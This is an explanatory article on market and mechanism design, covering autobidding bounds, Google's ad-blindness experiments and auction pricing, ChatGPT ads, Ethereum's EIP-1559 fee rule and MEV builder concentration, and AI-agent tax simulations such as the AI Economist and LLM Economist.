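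Without such knowledge, the improvements are small. Mehta found in 2022 that if the second-highest bidder sometimes wins when the top two bids are close, the bound for two bidders falls to about 1.9. A later version in which winners pay their own bids lowers it to 1.8. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, nobody had yet found a random rule that beats 2 regardless of the number of bidders.

The outcome also depends on the payment rule. If winners pay what they bid, and each program must use a single multiplier for all its bids, A can no longer get search 1 cheaply and use the savings on search 2. Every program with a target of 1 then bids its true value, which produces the best outcome. If programs can choose a separate bid for each auction, A bids almost nothing on search 1 and the bound returns to 2. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) points out that GSP, which Google's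 slides describe for search, has no such bound unless programs bid with a single multiplier.

A market may also have several equilibria, some much better than others. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) notes that any equilibrium is within a factor of 2 of the best one, but finding the best one, even approximately, is computationally hard. The programs may also never reach an equilibrium. With two bidders, the outcome can depend on their starting multipliers, and with three, the bids can cycle forever. For one common learning rule with budgets, the total value stays above half of the maximum even if bids never settle.

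All these bounds are for the worst case, so they don't measure how much value real ad auctions lose. Most also count only the value to advertisers. When researchers included the harm ads do to the people who see them, they found that a standard auction could do arbitrarily badly, although suitable minimum prices limited how badly it could do.

### How Google measured ad blindness

In the short term, a site can nearly always earn more by showing more ads. Over months, its users may learn that the ads are rarely useful and stop looking at them. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, who worked on search ads at Google, set out to measure this learning, which they called ads blindness, and its opposite, ads sightedness. Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, an essay on the harm ads do to websites, quotes the equation they used:

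$$\text{revenue} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{tasks}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{searches}}{\text{task}} \times \frac{\text{ads}}{\text{search}} \times \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{ad}} \times \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{click}}.$$

Suppose a site shows two ads on each of 1,000 searches, people click on 5 percent of the ads, and advertisers pay $1 per click. The site earns $100. It then raises the average number of ads to 2.5 per search. The extra ads are a little worse, so the click rate immediately drops to 4.5 percent, but revenue still rises to $112.50. A two-week test would show a clear success. If the click rate drifts down to 3.8 percent over the following months, revenue falls to $95, which is less than the site earned before the change.

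The usual way to test a change is an A/B test, which shows the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another. Running the test for longer is not enough to measure the effect of users' learning, because the immediate effect of the change also varies with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and this variation can be larger than the effect of learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the two.

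In the simpler one, both groups see the same ads for a period after the test. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced during the test. This gives reliable results, but only after the test has ended, which can take several months.

The second design measures learning while it happens. Google identifies browsers by cookies, small files that a site stores on them. It shows one group of browsers the new version every day. Each day it also draws a new random sample of browsers that normally get the old version, and shows them the new version for that day only. Both groups get the same version on the same day, so they differ only in what they were shown before. In the example above, users in the new sample would click on 4.5 percent of ads and those in the long-exposed group on 3.8 percent, so learning would have reduced clicks per ad by 16 percent.

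In ten such comparisons, which varied the number of ads and the ranking rules, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. It rose in some groups and fell in others, depending on the quality of the ads they saw. According to the team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), both the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it linked to affected users' willingness to click.

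### A new test for launches

A typical study took about three months, too long for a company that tests changes constantly. The researchers built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures of ad quality available within a short test. They used it to define an overall score for judging experiments. A change that raised revenue in the short term could now fail because of its predicted effect on future clicks. The model was based on few data points, because each one required a whole study, and it worked less well for changes to the design of the page.

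In 2011 Google also changed how it ranked ads to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. The blindness cost in its score works like Pigou's toll on the shortcut, since an ad that uses up people's attention has to bring in enough revenue to cover the damage. But this cost includes only harm that reduces Google's own income. It leaves out annoyance that never changes how people click, and blindness that users carry over to other companies' sites.

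The largest change was on smartphones, where Google cut the number of search ads by about half over two years. In one launch, it moved a tenth of traffic to the new version each week for ten weeks. Groups that had switched earlier clicked on ads more often than groups that had just switched, and the gain in click rate reached nearly 20 percent. Google estimated that the long-term effect on revenue would be positive.

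That estimate is hard to check. If the site shows half as many ads and people click on each one 20 percent more often, clicks fall by 40 percent. For revenue to hold steady, the other terms in the equation must together have risen by two thirds. Gwern guesses that people searched 50 to 70 percent more, but this assumes the price per click did not change, and advertisers competing for half as many places may well have bid more. The 20 percent figure also comes from a single launch, while it took several launches to halve the number of ads. Google found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks they brought to the site.

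Tests at other companies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. The music service Pandora varied the number of audio ads for 34 million listeners over 21 months. Each extra ad per hour cut listening time by about 2 percent, mostly because people listened on fewer days or stopped altogether. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes revenue and engagement as goals that often conflict. The experiment compared feeds with one ad in every three, six or nine items. More ads reduced use of the feed and, on Gwern's reading, added very little revenue.

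Facebook users seem to mind ads less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 people a browser extension, and hiding 82 percent of ads raised their time on the site by only 6 percent. This is consistent with Google's finding, because people who have learned to ignore ads can stay just as long. Time on the site therefore seems to be a poor measure of ad blindness.

### When both halves of a test share the same money

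Google's design tracks users, and Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments that divide users can't capture the effects on advertisers or their responses. In an A/B test, the same advertisers pay for the different ads shown to the two groups.

Suppose the advertisers on a site have budgets that add up to $1,000 a day, and they always spend all of it. The site tries a larger ad format on half of its visitors, who then click 50 percent more often at the same price per click. The site now earns $600 a day from these visitors and $400 from the rest. The test shows a 50 percent increase in revenue, but only because the new format drew money that advertisers would otherwise have spent on the other visitors. When the site launches the format for everyone, the advertisers still have only $1,000 a day and run out of it earlier, so revenue doesn't change.

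An error in the opposite direction is just as easy to make. If the site tests a price increase on half of its visitors, the increase will look like a failure because bidding programs will move their spending to the cheaper half, which they could not do if prices rose for everyone.

The site can remove the first error by splitting each advertiser's budget in two and reserving one part for each group of visitors. In the example, each group then has $500, and the test correctly shows no gain. But this design holds total budgets fixed, so if the larger ads brought in more customers, the test would miss any increase advertisers might later make to their budgets. The design also requires budgets large enough to divide.

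Another remedy is to split the market into clusters, so that advertisers who compete with each other are in the same cluster. Google tested price changes this way. It divided searches into "micro markets", with much competition within each and little between them, and raised prices in a random selection of them for several weeks. Shoe searches, for instance, could get the new prices while insurance searches kept the old ones. Google used models to predict what advertisers would do after a full launch. Department stores weaken this design because they bid on many kinds of search and can shift money from one cluster to another.

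An experiment can also switch the whole market back and forth between two conditions over time. From January to October 2017, Gwern showed banner ads on his website to either everyone or no one in random two-day blocks. He wanted to measure effects that pass between readers, such as fewer people sharing his pages, which a test on individual visitors would miss. He estimated that showing the ads to all readers would cut traffic by about 14 percent. Some blocks overlapped because the switch followed the date on each visitor's computer. He corrected for this using records of how many ads people had actually seen.

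Switching from one day to the next would work well for daily budgets, since most of the budget resets each morning. It would be useless for measuring ad blindness, which takes months to build up and does not disappear overnight.

### How Google raised the price of a click

Google could predict how users would react to ads over months, and also studied how far it could raise prices before advertisers reacted. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the US government's antitrust case that Google had used its monopoly power by "charging supracompetitive prices for general search text ads", meaning prices higher than competition would allow (quoted in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*).

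The slides describe Google's pricing mechanisms as "designed to extract value from advertisers" while losing as few clicks as possible. Three of these mechanisms came up at the trial.

The first, Project Momiji, gave the runner-up a built-in advantage. It followed a 2016 finding by Google, described in testimony by the economist Michael Whinston, that runner-up bids were often only 80 percent of the winner's (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). In the example of the two shoe shops, a 15 percent advantage would make B's $1.60 count as $1.84. A would still win but would pay 24 cents more for the same click.

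A second mechanism, squashing, moves every ad's predicted click rate towards the highest one in the auction. Suppose A and B both bid $2.00 per click, A's click rate is 10 percent and B's is 5 percent. Ignoring blindness costs, A wins and pays $1.00 per click, or $1.50 if Google counts B's click rate as 7.5 percent. But if B raises its bid to $3.00, squashing lets it win with a score of 22.5 cents against A's 20. B's ad still gets half as many clicks as A's, and brings in at most 15 cents each time it is shown. In its slides, Google calls such side effects efficiency loss and describes them as a natural outcome of any pricing mechanism.

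The third mechanism randomly swaps two bidders, and resembles the random rules that improve the worst case for return-target programs. According to Digiday's *Google’s antitrust trial spotlights search ads on the final day*, Google said the swaps helped prevent runaway auctions, while the Justice Department said they raised average prices by pushing advertisers to bid higher to avoid being swapped. Both effects are possible, so the use of random swaps does not show whether a platform is pursuing total value or its own revenue.

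Google raised ad prices by 5 to 15 percent at a time, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency*. Judge Mehta found that Google kept the increases small so that advertisers would mistake them for the "noise" of ordinary auctions, according to The Current. Google's surveys showed that advertisers noticed the higher costs but did not know that Google had caused them. A bidding program that targets a set return can make a price rise even harder to see. It buys less advertising to keep the return on target, so the advertiser's reported return stays the same and only the number of sales falls.

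Short-term revenue goals were part of the reason. Search Engine Land quotes a May 2019 email in which Jerry Dischler, Google's advertising chief, warned his team about missing its quota for a second straight quarter. He wrote that Google's share price would fall as a result, and that another $100,000 in stock losses would hurt morale among staff in expensive cities. Dischler described his teams as "shaking the cushions" to find the revenue that Google had led investors to expect.

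Google said that squashing helped smaller advertisers, but Mehta found that the record did not support this. Google also argued that companies could advertise elsewhere, such as on social media. The government replied that advertisers do not see social media as a substitute for search. The slides give Google a little support, since they list "good value sharing" with advertisers as an aim and warn against pricing that makes them lower their bids or leave. But this restraint depends on advertisers having an alternative to Google. Users could ignore bad ads, which gave Google a reason to count the long-term cost of showing them, but advertisers had no equally easy way to respond to higher prices.

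Mehta's remedies opinion of September 2025 requires Google to disclose auction changes that could raise advertisers' costs. The requirement steers the market by informing advertisers, but leaves pricing to Google. Advertisers will more easily tell a deliberate price increase from random variation, though those who depend on search may pay it anyway.

### Advertising in AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants are now making the same choices about ads, with less experience to draw on. On 31 August 2026 OpenAI announced that advertising in ChatGPT had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after its launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls advertising one pillar of the business, alongside subscriptions. By October the ads were running in 89 countries.

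In ChatGPT, the auction comes at the end of a longer process than in web search. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a custom language model first infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and auctions then decide which sponsored placements appear. The system also searches for ads that match the topic. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that all of this runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so a slow ad does not delay the reply. This separation doesn't settle how many ads to show or how users will feel about them after a year.

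Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) modelled that decision for AI services that can earn money from both ads and subscriptions. In their model, the best policy is a cutoff rule that shows an ad only if it earns more now than an ad-free answer is worth in the long run. Suppose an ad brings in 3 cents but lowers the user's chance of subscribing by 1 in 5,000, and a subscription is worth $200. The company should leave the ad out, because it loses 4 cents in expected future income to earn 3 cents now. This future loss is Google's blindness cost with lost subscriptions added, and it is just as hard to estimate, because a change of 1 in 5,000 is too small to detect in a short test.

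MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI's announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they did not see results from ChatGPT ads. In October OpenAI introduced a more visual ad format and expanded its tools for measuring what ads do for businesses, according to *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Such tools can show an advertiser whether a campaign brought in customers. But OpenAI would need a comparison like Google's, between people who have seen the ads for months and people seeing them for the first time, to find out whether ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are learning to ignore them. OpenAI would still learn little from that comparison about sellers competing for the attention of AI shopping agents, which may not look at ads as people do.

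## Ethereum's automatic fees and its market for transaction order

Ethereum runs on public rules, unlike Google's ad auctions. Many computers jointly keep its ledger, which records payments in Ethereum's own currency, ether (ETH), along with trades and other operations. The computers add a new batch of transactions, called a block, every 12 or 13 seconds. Space in each block is limited because every computer in the network has to rerun every transaction in it. Wallet programs bid for this space on behalf of ordinary users, and trading programs bid against them.

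Ethereum's developers have tried to steer both the price of space in a block and who decides the order of transactions within it. The price rule they adopted in 2021 mostly worked as its designers expected. They also tried to keep control over ordering from concentrating, which protected one group of participants but concentrated control in another.

### A fee that changes with every block

Ethereum measures computing work in units of gas, and a simple payment takes 21,000 units. Until August 2021, users bid a price per unit, and the miner who had won the right to add the next block picked the highest bids. Winners paid what they had bid, so users had to guess what everyone else would bid. Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, compares this to buying a house in a competitive market. The rule that replaced it was meant to make paying fees more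 like shopping on Amazon, where buyers take or leave the listed price.

Under the new rule, known by its proposal number as EIP-1559, the network itself sets a price per unit of gas, the base fee. After every block it calculates

$$\text{new base fee} = \text{old base fee} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{8} \cdot \frac{\text{gas used} - \text{target}}{\text{target}}\right).$$

At launch the target was 15 million units and the maximum was 30 million. A full block therefore raises the fee by 12.5 percent, and an empty one lowers it by the same percentage. Ten full blocks in a row multiply the fee by $1.125^{10}$, or about 3.25, in just over two minutes. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies it by $9/8 \times 7/8 = 63/64$, which leaves it about 1.6 percent lower.

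Users state the most they will pay per unit and include a small tip for the miner. If the base fee is 100 gwei (billionths of an ether), a user with a limit of 200 and a tip of 4 pays 104. The miner gets only the tip, and the network destroys the rest. If miners kept the base fee, they could secretly refund part of it to favoured users, and the fixed price would turn back into an auction.

Blocks can grow to twice the target size, so they can absorb a short surge in demand. In Roughgarden's example, demand doubles for six blocks. With fixed-size blocks, the price that balances supply and demand would jump from 33 to 117 gwei and then back. Under the new rule, the base fee climbs slowly to 62 gwei while larger blocks take in the extra transactions.

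### What the forecasts got right

Roughgarden published his forecasts eight months before the launch. He expected no fee rule to lower average fees by much, because fees depend on demand and capacity. In his example, doubling capacity cuts the balancing price from 117 to 33 gwei, which a better auction could not do. But he expected fees to vary less and some users to wait less. He also expected bidding to become simple because, except when demand rose suddenly, users could do no better than state what a transaction was worth to them. He later proved this result about bidding in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021).

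The first measurements were consistent with his claims. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared about two weeks of data from before the launch with two weeks from after it. Fees hardly changed at first but began to rise about two weeks after the launch, and the researchers could not tell whether the rule was responsible. The median wait fell from 16.9 to 10.4 seconds. Transactions that used the new way of bidding paid a median of 45 gwei, against 54 for those that used the old one, though early adopters may have been more skilled.

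Roughgarden analysed the incentives within each block, but not whether the fee would stabilise over many blocks. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) studied that question before the launch and found that the answer depends on how much users differ in what they would pay. The fee settles when some would pay far more than others, because a slight increase then drives away only a few of them. When all would pay about the same, the fee admits either nearly everyone or nearly no one, so it does not settle.

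Suppose many users would pay up to 100 gwei and nobody would pay more. At a base fee of 95, the block fills up and the fee rises to 107. The next block is empty, so the fee falls to 93.5, and the block after that is full again. Huberman and Hogg found this kind of overshooting in computer networks. By Leonardos and colleagues' formula, the fee will settle if the highest and lowest amounts that users would pay differ by at least 14 percent of the average. This figure assumes that the amounts are evenly spread and that all users together would just fill a block. With more demand, the fee can become chaotic, but it still ends up within 12.5 percent of the balancing price.

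Both the stable fee and the unstable blocks appeared within weeks. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a calm stretch of 450 blocks in which the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei while blocks swung between empty and full. It also reports that the rule reacted slowly to surges. On 14 August 2021, the average price per unit jumped from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. The base fee would have taken 30 full blocks, or more than six minutes, to rise by the same factor. Until it caught up, users went back to outbidding each other, and one miner earned 45.6 ETH from a block that would normally have brought in about 2.

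A step larger than one eighth would handle surges better but worsen the swings in calm periods. Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore proposed a step that grows during surges and shrinks when demand is stable. It outperformed the fixed step in their simulations.

The swings do less harm than they might seem to, because the rule's main goal is an average block size. When full and empty blocks alternate, each pair lowers the fee by 1.6 percent, so every so often two full blocks in a row have to make up for it. If a share $p$ of blocks is full and the rest are empty, the fee has no long-term drift only when

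$$p \ln\tfrac{9}{8} + (1-p)\ln\tfrac{7}{8} = 0,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.531$. A full block is twice the target, so the average block is about 6.3 percent above it. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, proved that this is the worst case even if the fee is chaotic, and that the long-term average never falls below the target. The actual excess was 2.9 percent at first and later 2.0 percent. They also showed that a slightly different formula, which divides the fee by 9/8 after an empty block instead of multiplying it by 7/8, would remove the excess altogether.

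### How to profit from the order of transactions

The base fee is a price for space in a block, regardless of the transaction's position there. In a footnote, Roughgarden assumed that a transaction is worth the same in any position, and excluded the programs that compete to be first. For those programs, the right position can be worth thousands of dollars.

Much of the trading on Ethereum takes place in pools that each hold two currencies. In the simplest kind, the product of the two amounts must stay the same, so every purchase of a token raises its price. Suppose a small pool holds 60,000 tokens and 60,000 digital dollars, and a user wants to spend $18,000 on tokens. Without interference, the user would get 13,846 tokens at an average of $1.30 each. But the order is public while it waits for a place in a block, so a trading program can arrange to buy just before it and sell just after it,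 which is called a sandwich trade.

| Step | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Program buys 10,000 tokens for $12,000 | 50,000 | 72,000 |
| User buys 10,000 tokens for $18,000 | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Program sells 10,000 tokens for $18,000 | 50,000 | 72,000 |

Ignoring fees, the program makes $6,000, and the user gets 3,846 fewer tokens for the same money. Users can protect themselves by setting the trade to cancel if they would get fewer than a chosen number of tokens. However, a program that can read this limit can calculate how far to push the price without cancelling the trade.

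Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. Some of it comes from useful arbitrage, which brings prices in different pools together. Programs that compete for such opportunities offer part of their profit to whoever arranges the block.

The 2021 fee rule was meant to improve the pricing of space, but it also made income from exploiting the order of transactions more important to miners, because they no longer received most of the ordinary fees. Liu and colleagues estimated this income from payments through Flashbots, by far the largest service for such trades. They found that it rose from about 15 to about 30 percent of miners' income, excluding the fixed block reward, and warned that this might lead miners to invest more in extracting MEV.

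### Splitting the job in two

Ethereum was also preparing to replace miners with validators, who put down a deposit and take turns proposing blocks. In June 2021 Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, warned that MEV could drive small validators out. A group of validators ten times larger gets ten times as many turns and can also afford much better software for finding profitable orderings. Ordinary rewards don't have this problem, because they give small and large validators the same rate of return.

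Buterin's *Proposer/block builder separation-friendly fee market designs* would split the job between proposers and specialists called builders. Builders put blocks together and offer the proposer a payment. The proposer commits to the highest offer without seeing what is in the block, and the builder publishes the contents only after that. This prevents proposers from stealing a builder's profitable trades. It also makes the proposer's task so simple that someone with an ordinary computer can earn as much per turn as a large company.

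When validators replaced miners in September 2022, many began using MEV-Boost, an add-on program that works much like this. Trading programs send bundles of transactions to builders, and intermediaries called relays check the finished blocks and pass the best offers to proposers. Within two months, more than 85 percent of blocks were produced this way, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV research. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* that the share was above 92.5 percent by December 2025.

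*An Observation on Ethereum's Blockspace Market* credits the system with keeping validators decentralised, which was its purpose. But Zhang and colleagues' figures show that block building became much more concentrated.

| Period | Builders' share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | No builder above 20% |
| September 2024 | Titan and Beaverbuild together 87.7% |
| October 2024 to August 2025 | Titan, Beaverbuild and rsync-builder together about 90% |
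| January 2026 | BuilderNet, a newer group, 25.5% |

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) compares this market with the earlier one using the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of all percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for builders was 3,186, about 2.5 times the figure for miners before the change.

### Why a few builders win

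Suppose the public transactions waiting for a block are worth 0.05 ETH to any builder, and one builder also receives private orders worth 0.03 ETH. Its rivals can't offer the proposer more than 0.05 ETH without losing money, so it can win by offering 0.051 ETH and keep 0.029 ETH. Traders want their orders in the next block, so they prefer to send them to builders that win often. A builder that wins often therefore gets more private orders, while a newcomer with none has trouble getting started.

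Zhang and colleagues examined transactions from September 2023 to August 2025 and identified 75 streams of orders sent only to one or a few builders. These streams produced 71 percent of builders' revenue from trading. The leading builders' market shares rose and fell with this income while they were becoming dominant, but the link weakened after October 2024. The researchers conclude that the leaders were by then established enough to hold their position in other ways, including subsidies to traders. This part of the evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish causation.

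Proposers' incentives also keep block building concentrated. A proposer who turns down the dominant builder's offer loses money immediately, while any benefit from a more competitive market goes mostly to others. Some builders also put market share ahead of immediate profit and offer proposers more than a block brings in.

### Was the concentration foreseen?

People on Ethereum's research forum foresaw both the concentration and its main cause. The opening post of *Block builder centralization* raised the possibility that Ethereum might end up with a single builder. It argued that access to valuable transactions would matter more than clever software, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues later found. A reply predicted private pools of orders with strong network effects, and expected the dominant builder to be the one that exploited users most.

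Buterin had accepted some concentration in exchange for a larger network. His December 2021 essay *Endgame*, summarised by NDTV (2021), described a future in which a few powerful computers produce the blocks and many small validators check them. So the forecasts were right about the direction and the mechanism, though they did not predict how large the leading builders' shares would be.

In the discussion of Buterin's original proposal, one participant worried that the market could become concentrated in another way. A builder might win the bidding for a block and then never publish it. Proposers who had lost money this way would deal only with builders they trusted, and might never return to an open market. Under MEV-Boost, relays reduce this risk because they hold the full block before the proposer commits to it, but block building still became concentrated through private orders.

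The concentration worries developers because a builder that produces half the blocks can delay transactions by leaving them out of its blocks. A technical failure at such a builder could also disrupt the whole network.

### BuilderNet and the Glamsterdam upgrade

Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind set up BuilderNet to make block building less centralised. Its members share orders inside secure hardware that is meant to keep them private. But Zhang and colleagues found that BuilderNet's orders came from almost the same sources as Beaverbuild's, so it had mostly taken over Beaverbuild's share. They also object that cooperating members no longer bid against each other. BuilderNet's 25.5 percent share is therefore weak evidence that competition has returned.

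Ethereum's developers are preparing an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which will write the separation of builders and proposers into Ethereum's own rules, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*. Proposers will then no longer have to rely on relays. The limit on block size is also set to rise to 200 million units of gas, more than six times the 2021 maximum. By Roughgarden's reasoning, extra capacity can lower fees, but larger blocks also give every computer in the network more work. Another part of the upgrade, which changes how much gas some operations require, remains as planned, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*.

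Progress has been slow. *Proposer/Builder Separation material* lists research notes that include a detailed design from October 2021 and a case for building the separation into Ethereum from May 2023. Daodu's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Slipped Again. Sepolia Now Targets October 6* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Glamsterdam upgrade had already missed one test date and the window for its full launch had moved back by months. Another public test, on the Hoodi network, has moved from 26 October to 15 December. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that, as of late November, the developers had still not set a date for the main network.

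Researchers disagree about whether the separation is worth making permanent. Zhang and colleagues argue that it causes the concentration among builders, because a builder that offers a thousandth of an ether less than the winner earns nothing, and every win makes the next one easier. They call for fundamentally rethinking how Ethereum produces blocks. Defenders of the separation argue that validators might have become concentrated themselves if each had needed its own trading software. Both arguments can be correct, in which case the upgrade will reduce the need to trust relays while the same few builders keep winning.

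Buterin has proposed further measures to stop block building from becoming too centralised. An older idea would let other validators list transactions that the next block must include. This would make it harder for a dominant builder to exclude a transaction, even if the builder's market share stayed the same. It would not prevent sandwich trades, because the builder would still choose the order of transactions.

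## Simulated economies used to test policy

Roughgarden could forecast much of the effect of Ethereum's fee rule with algebra, because the rule sets one price for one good. An income tax is harder to forecast because it affects how much people work, what they buy and whom they buy it from. Governments also can't test many versions of a tax on their citizens, so researchers have built small artificial economies in which programs take the place of taxpayers.

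### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), most of them at the software company Salesforce, built the best-known example, *The AI Economist*. Four agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade these materials and build houses, which earn them coins. Training rewards each agent for coins, with diminishing returns, and penalises it for work. More skilled agents earn more per house. Without being assigned roles, the least skilled learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

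A run covers ten tax years. At the start of each year, another learning program, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

The planner's reward is productivity (total income) multiplied by equality (one minus the Gini index). The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. Suppose a tax raises equality from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers total income from 1,000 coins to 800. The product rises from 400 to 480, so the planner learns to favour the tax, whereas a planner rewarded only for total income would learn to abolish it.

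This is the designer's problem from Pigou's town, except that the agents' behaviour is learned rather than set by a formula. It is hard to solve because the planner and the agents learn at the same time, and each changes the problem the other faces. If the planner tries a tax of 90 percent early on, agents may learn that working is never worthwhile and stop exploring. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first. They then introduced taxes with a ceiling that rose slowly from 10 to 100 percent, and gave the planner a bonus for varying its rates so that the agents learned to cope with many tax schedules.

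The trained planner's tax schedule raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent compared with no taxes. The product of equality and productivity was 16 percent higher than under the next best schedule, which came from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

### Why the formula fell behind

Saez's formula gives the best tax rate at each level of income:

$$\tau = \frac{1-G}{1-G+\alpha e}.$$

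Here $G$ is the value society places on an extra dollar for people who earn more than this level, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The value of $\alpha$ is higher when many people earn close to this level and few earn more. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1 percent. With $G = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 2$, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26 percent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9 percent.

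Those two elasticities come from a second paper, also called *The AI Economist*, in which Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) looked for the source of the planner's advantage. A standard regression on the simulated tax records gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best with a value of about 3. Much of the difference came from trade. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, which lowered their price and reduced the poorest agents' income, even though those agents' own tax rate had not changed. The formula leaves out this externality because it assumes that people's responses to a tax do not affect each other.

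The second paper also made the comparison fairer by using whichever elasticity worked best for the formula. The planner's lead was then 12 percent with four agents and 8.6 percent with ten. On another welfare measure, which gives more weight to low-income agents, the lead was 8 percent with four agents and 2 percent with ten. In a much simpler economy that met Saez's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same rates as the formula, which suggests that the training method works.

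### Tax avoidance and a test with people

High earners in the simulation learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 100 coins and 20 percent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, while one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays only 60. The agents did this under the planner's schedule and Saez's, both of which taxed some high incomes at lower rates than middle incomes, but not under a version of the US schedule, whose rates only rise with income. The planner kept its lead despite the avoidance, probably because it had trained against agents that were learning to avoid tax in this way.

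In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people. Groups of four online workers played a version of the game for real money, with 58 workers in one round and 57 in another. The planner's tax schedule roughly matched Saez's on equality multiplied by productivity and beat it on a measure that favours poorer players. But the researchers had removed trading because they could not make it easy enough to use. In the simulation, the planner's taxes had raised equality partly through trade, so the test left out part of their expected advantage. People also blocked each other's access to materials, which the programs had not learned to do.

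Zheng and colleagues write that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to every new tax. This is true of the responses the simulation allows, such as working less or shifting income between years, but the simulated taxpayers can't emigrate, hide income or vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people having no responses outside the model. Zheng and colleagues said their taxes were not ready for real use.

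### Taxpayers built on language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained agents with 100 simulated workers, all running on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has a written biography. One, for example, is a 32-year-old founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers' earning power follows US census data, and they choose how many hours to work. A planner running on the same model reads the results and adjusts the tax brackets at the start of each tax year.

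Welfare depended heavily on the length of the tax year. When the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, welfare reached only 62 percent of the optimum, because workers had no time to adjust. It reached 90 percent with 128 steps, and longer years brought no further gain. Google's short ad tests had a similar problem.

In the paper's detailed results, the planner raised welfare by 93 percent compared with current US tax rates, while a schedule in the style of Saez raised it by 114 percent. The abstract nevertheless reports that the planner improves on Saez's approach. The Saez-style schedule had an advantage, however, because the researchers found it by testing changes to the planner's own rates.

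The welfare measure divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income, so it can rise even when everyone is worse off, as long as incomes fall faster than utility. Neither figure therefore means that workers were about twice as well off. A planner that pursued this measure in a real economy could score well by discouraging work.

Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the winner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on whose taxes were in force.

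Other projects try to bring simulated economies closer to real data. *MALLES* (2026) argues that most earlier systems handle people's responses to prices poorly, and trains its agents on records of real transactions. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) compares the ups and downs of a simulated economy with real data on output and consumer prices, and checks whether booms and recessions come at the right times. A simulation that does well on such a test fits the past but, as Lucas warned, may not predict the effects of a new policy.

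### A town where every rupee is on record

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) puts 100 agents in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara, Nepal. The town has 762 businesses with 3,981 items on their menus. The agents work shifts, buy food and talk to each other, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. In most runs, the agents are built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B.

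Money enters or leaves the town only through accounts for tourists and the government. A second program checked the records by recalculating every agent's balance from its transactions, and the figures matched exactly in all 91 runs the researchers used. The researchers could therefore trace what happened to extra money. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of tourists by a factor of 12.

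| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
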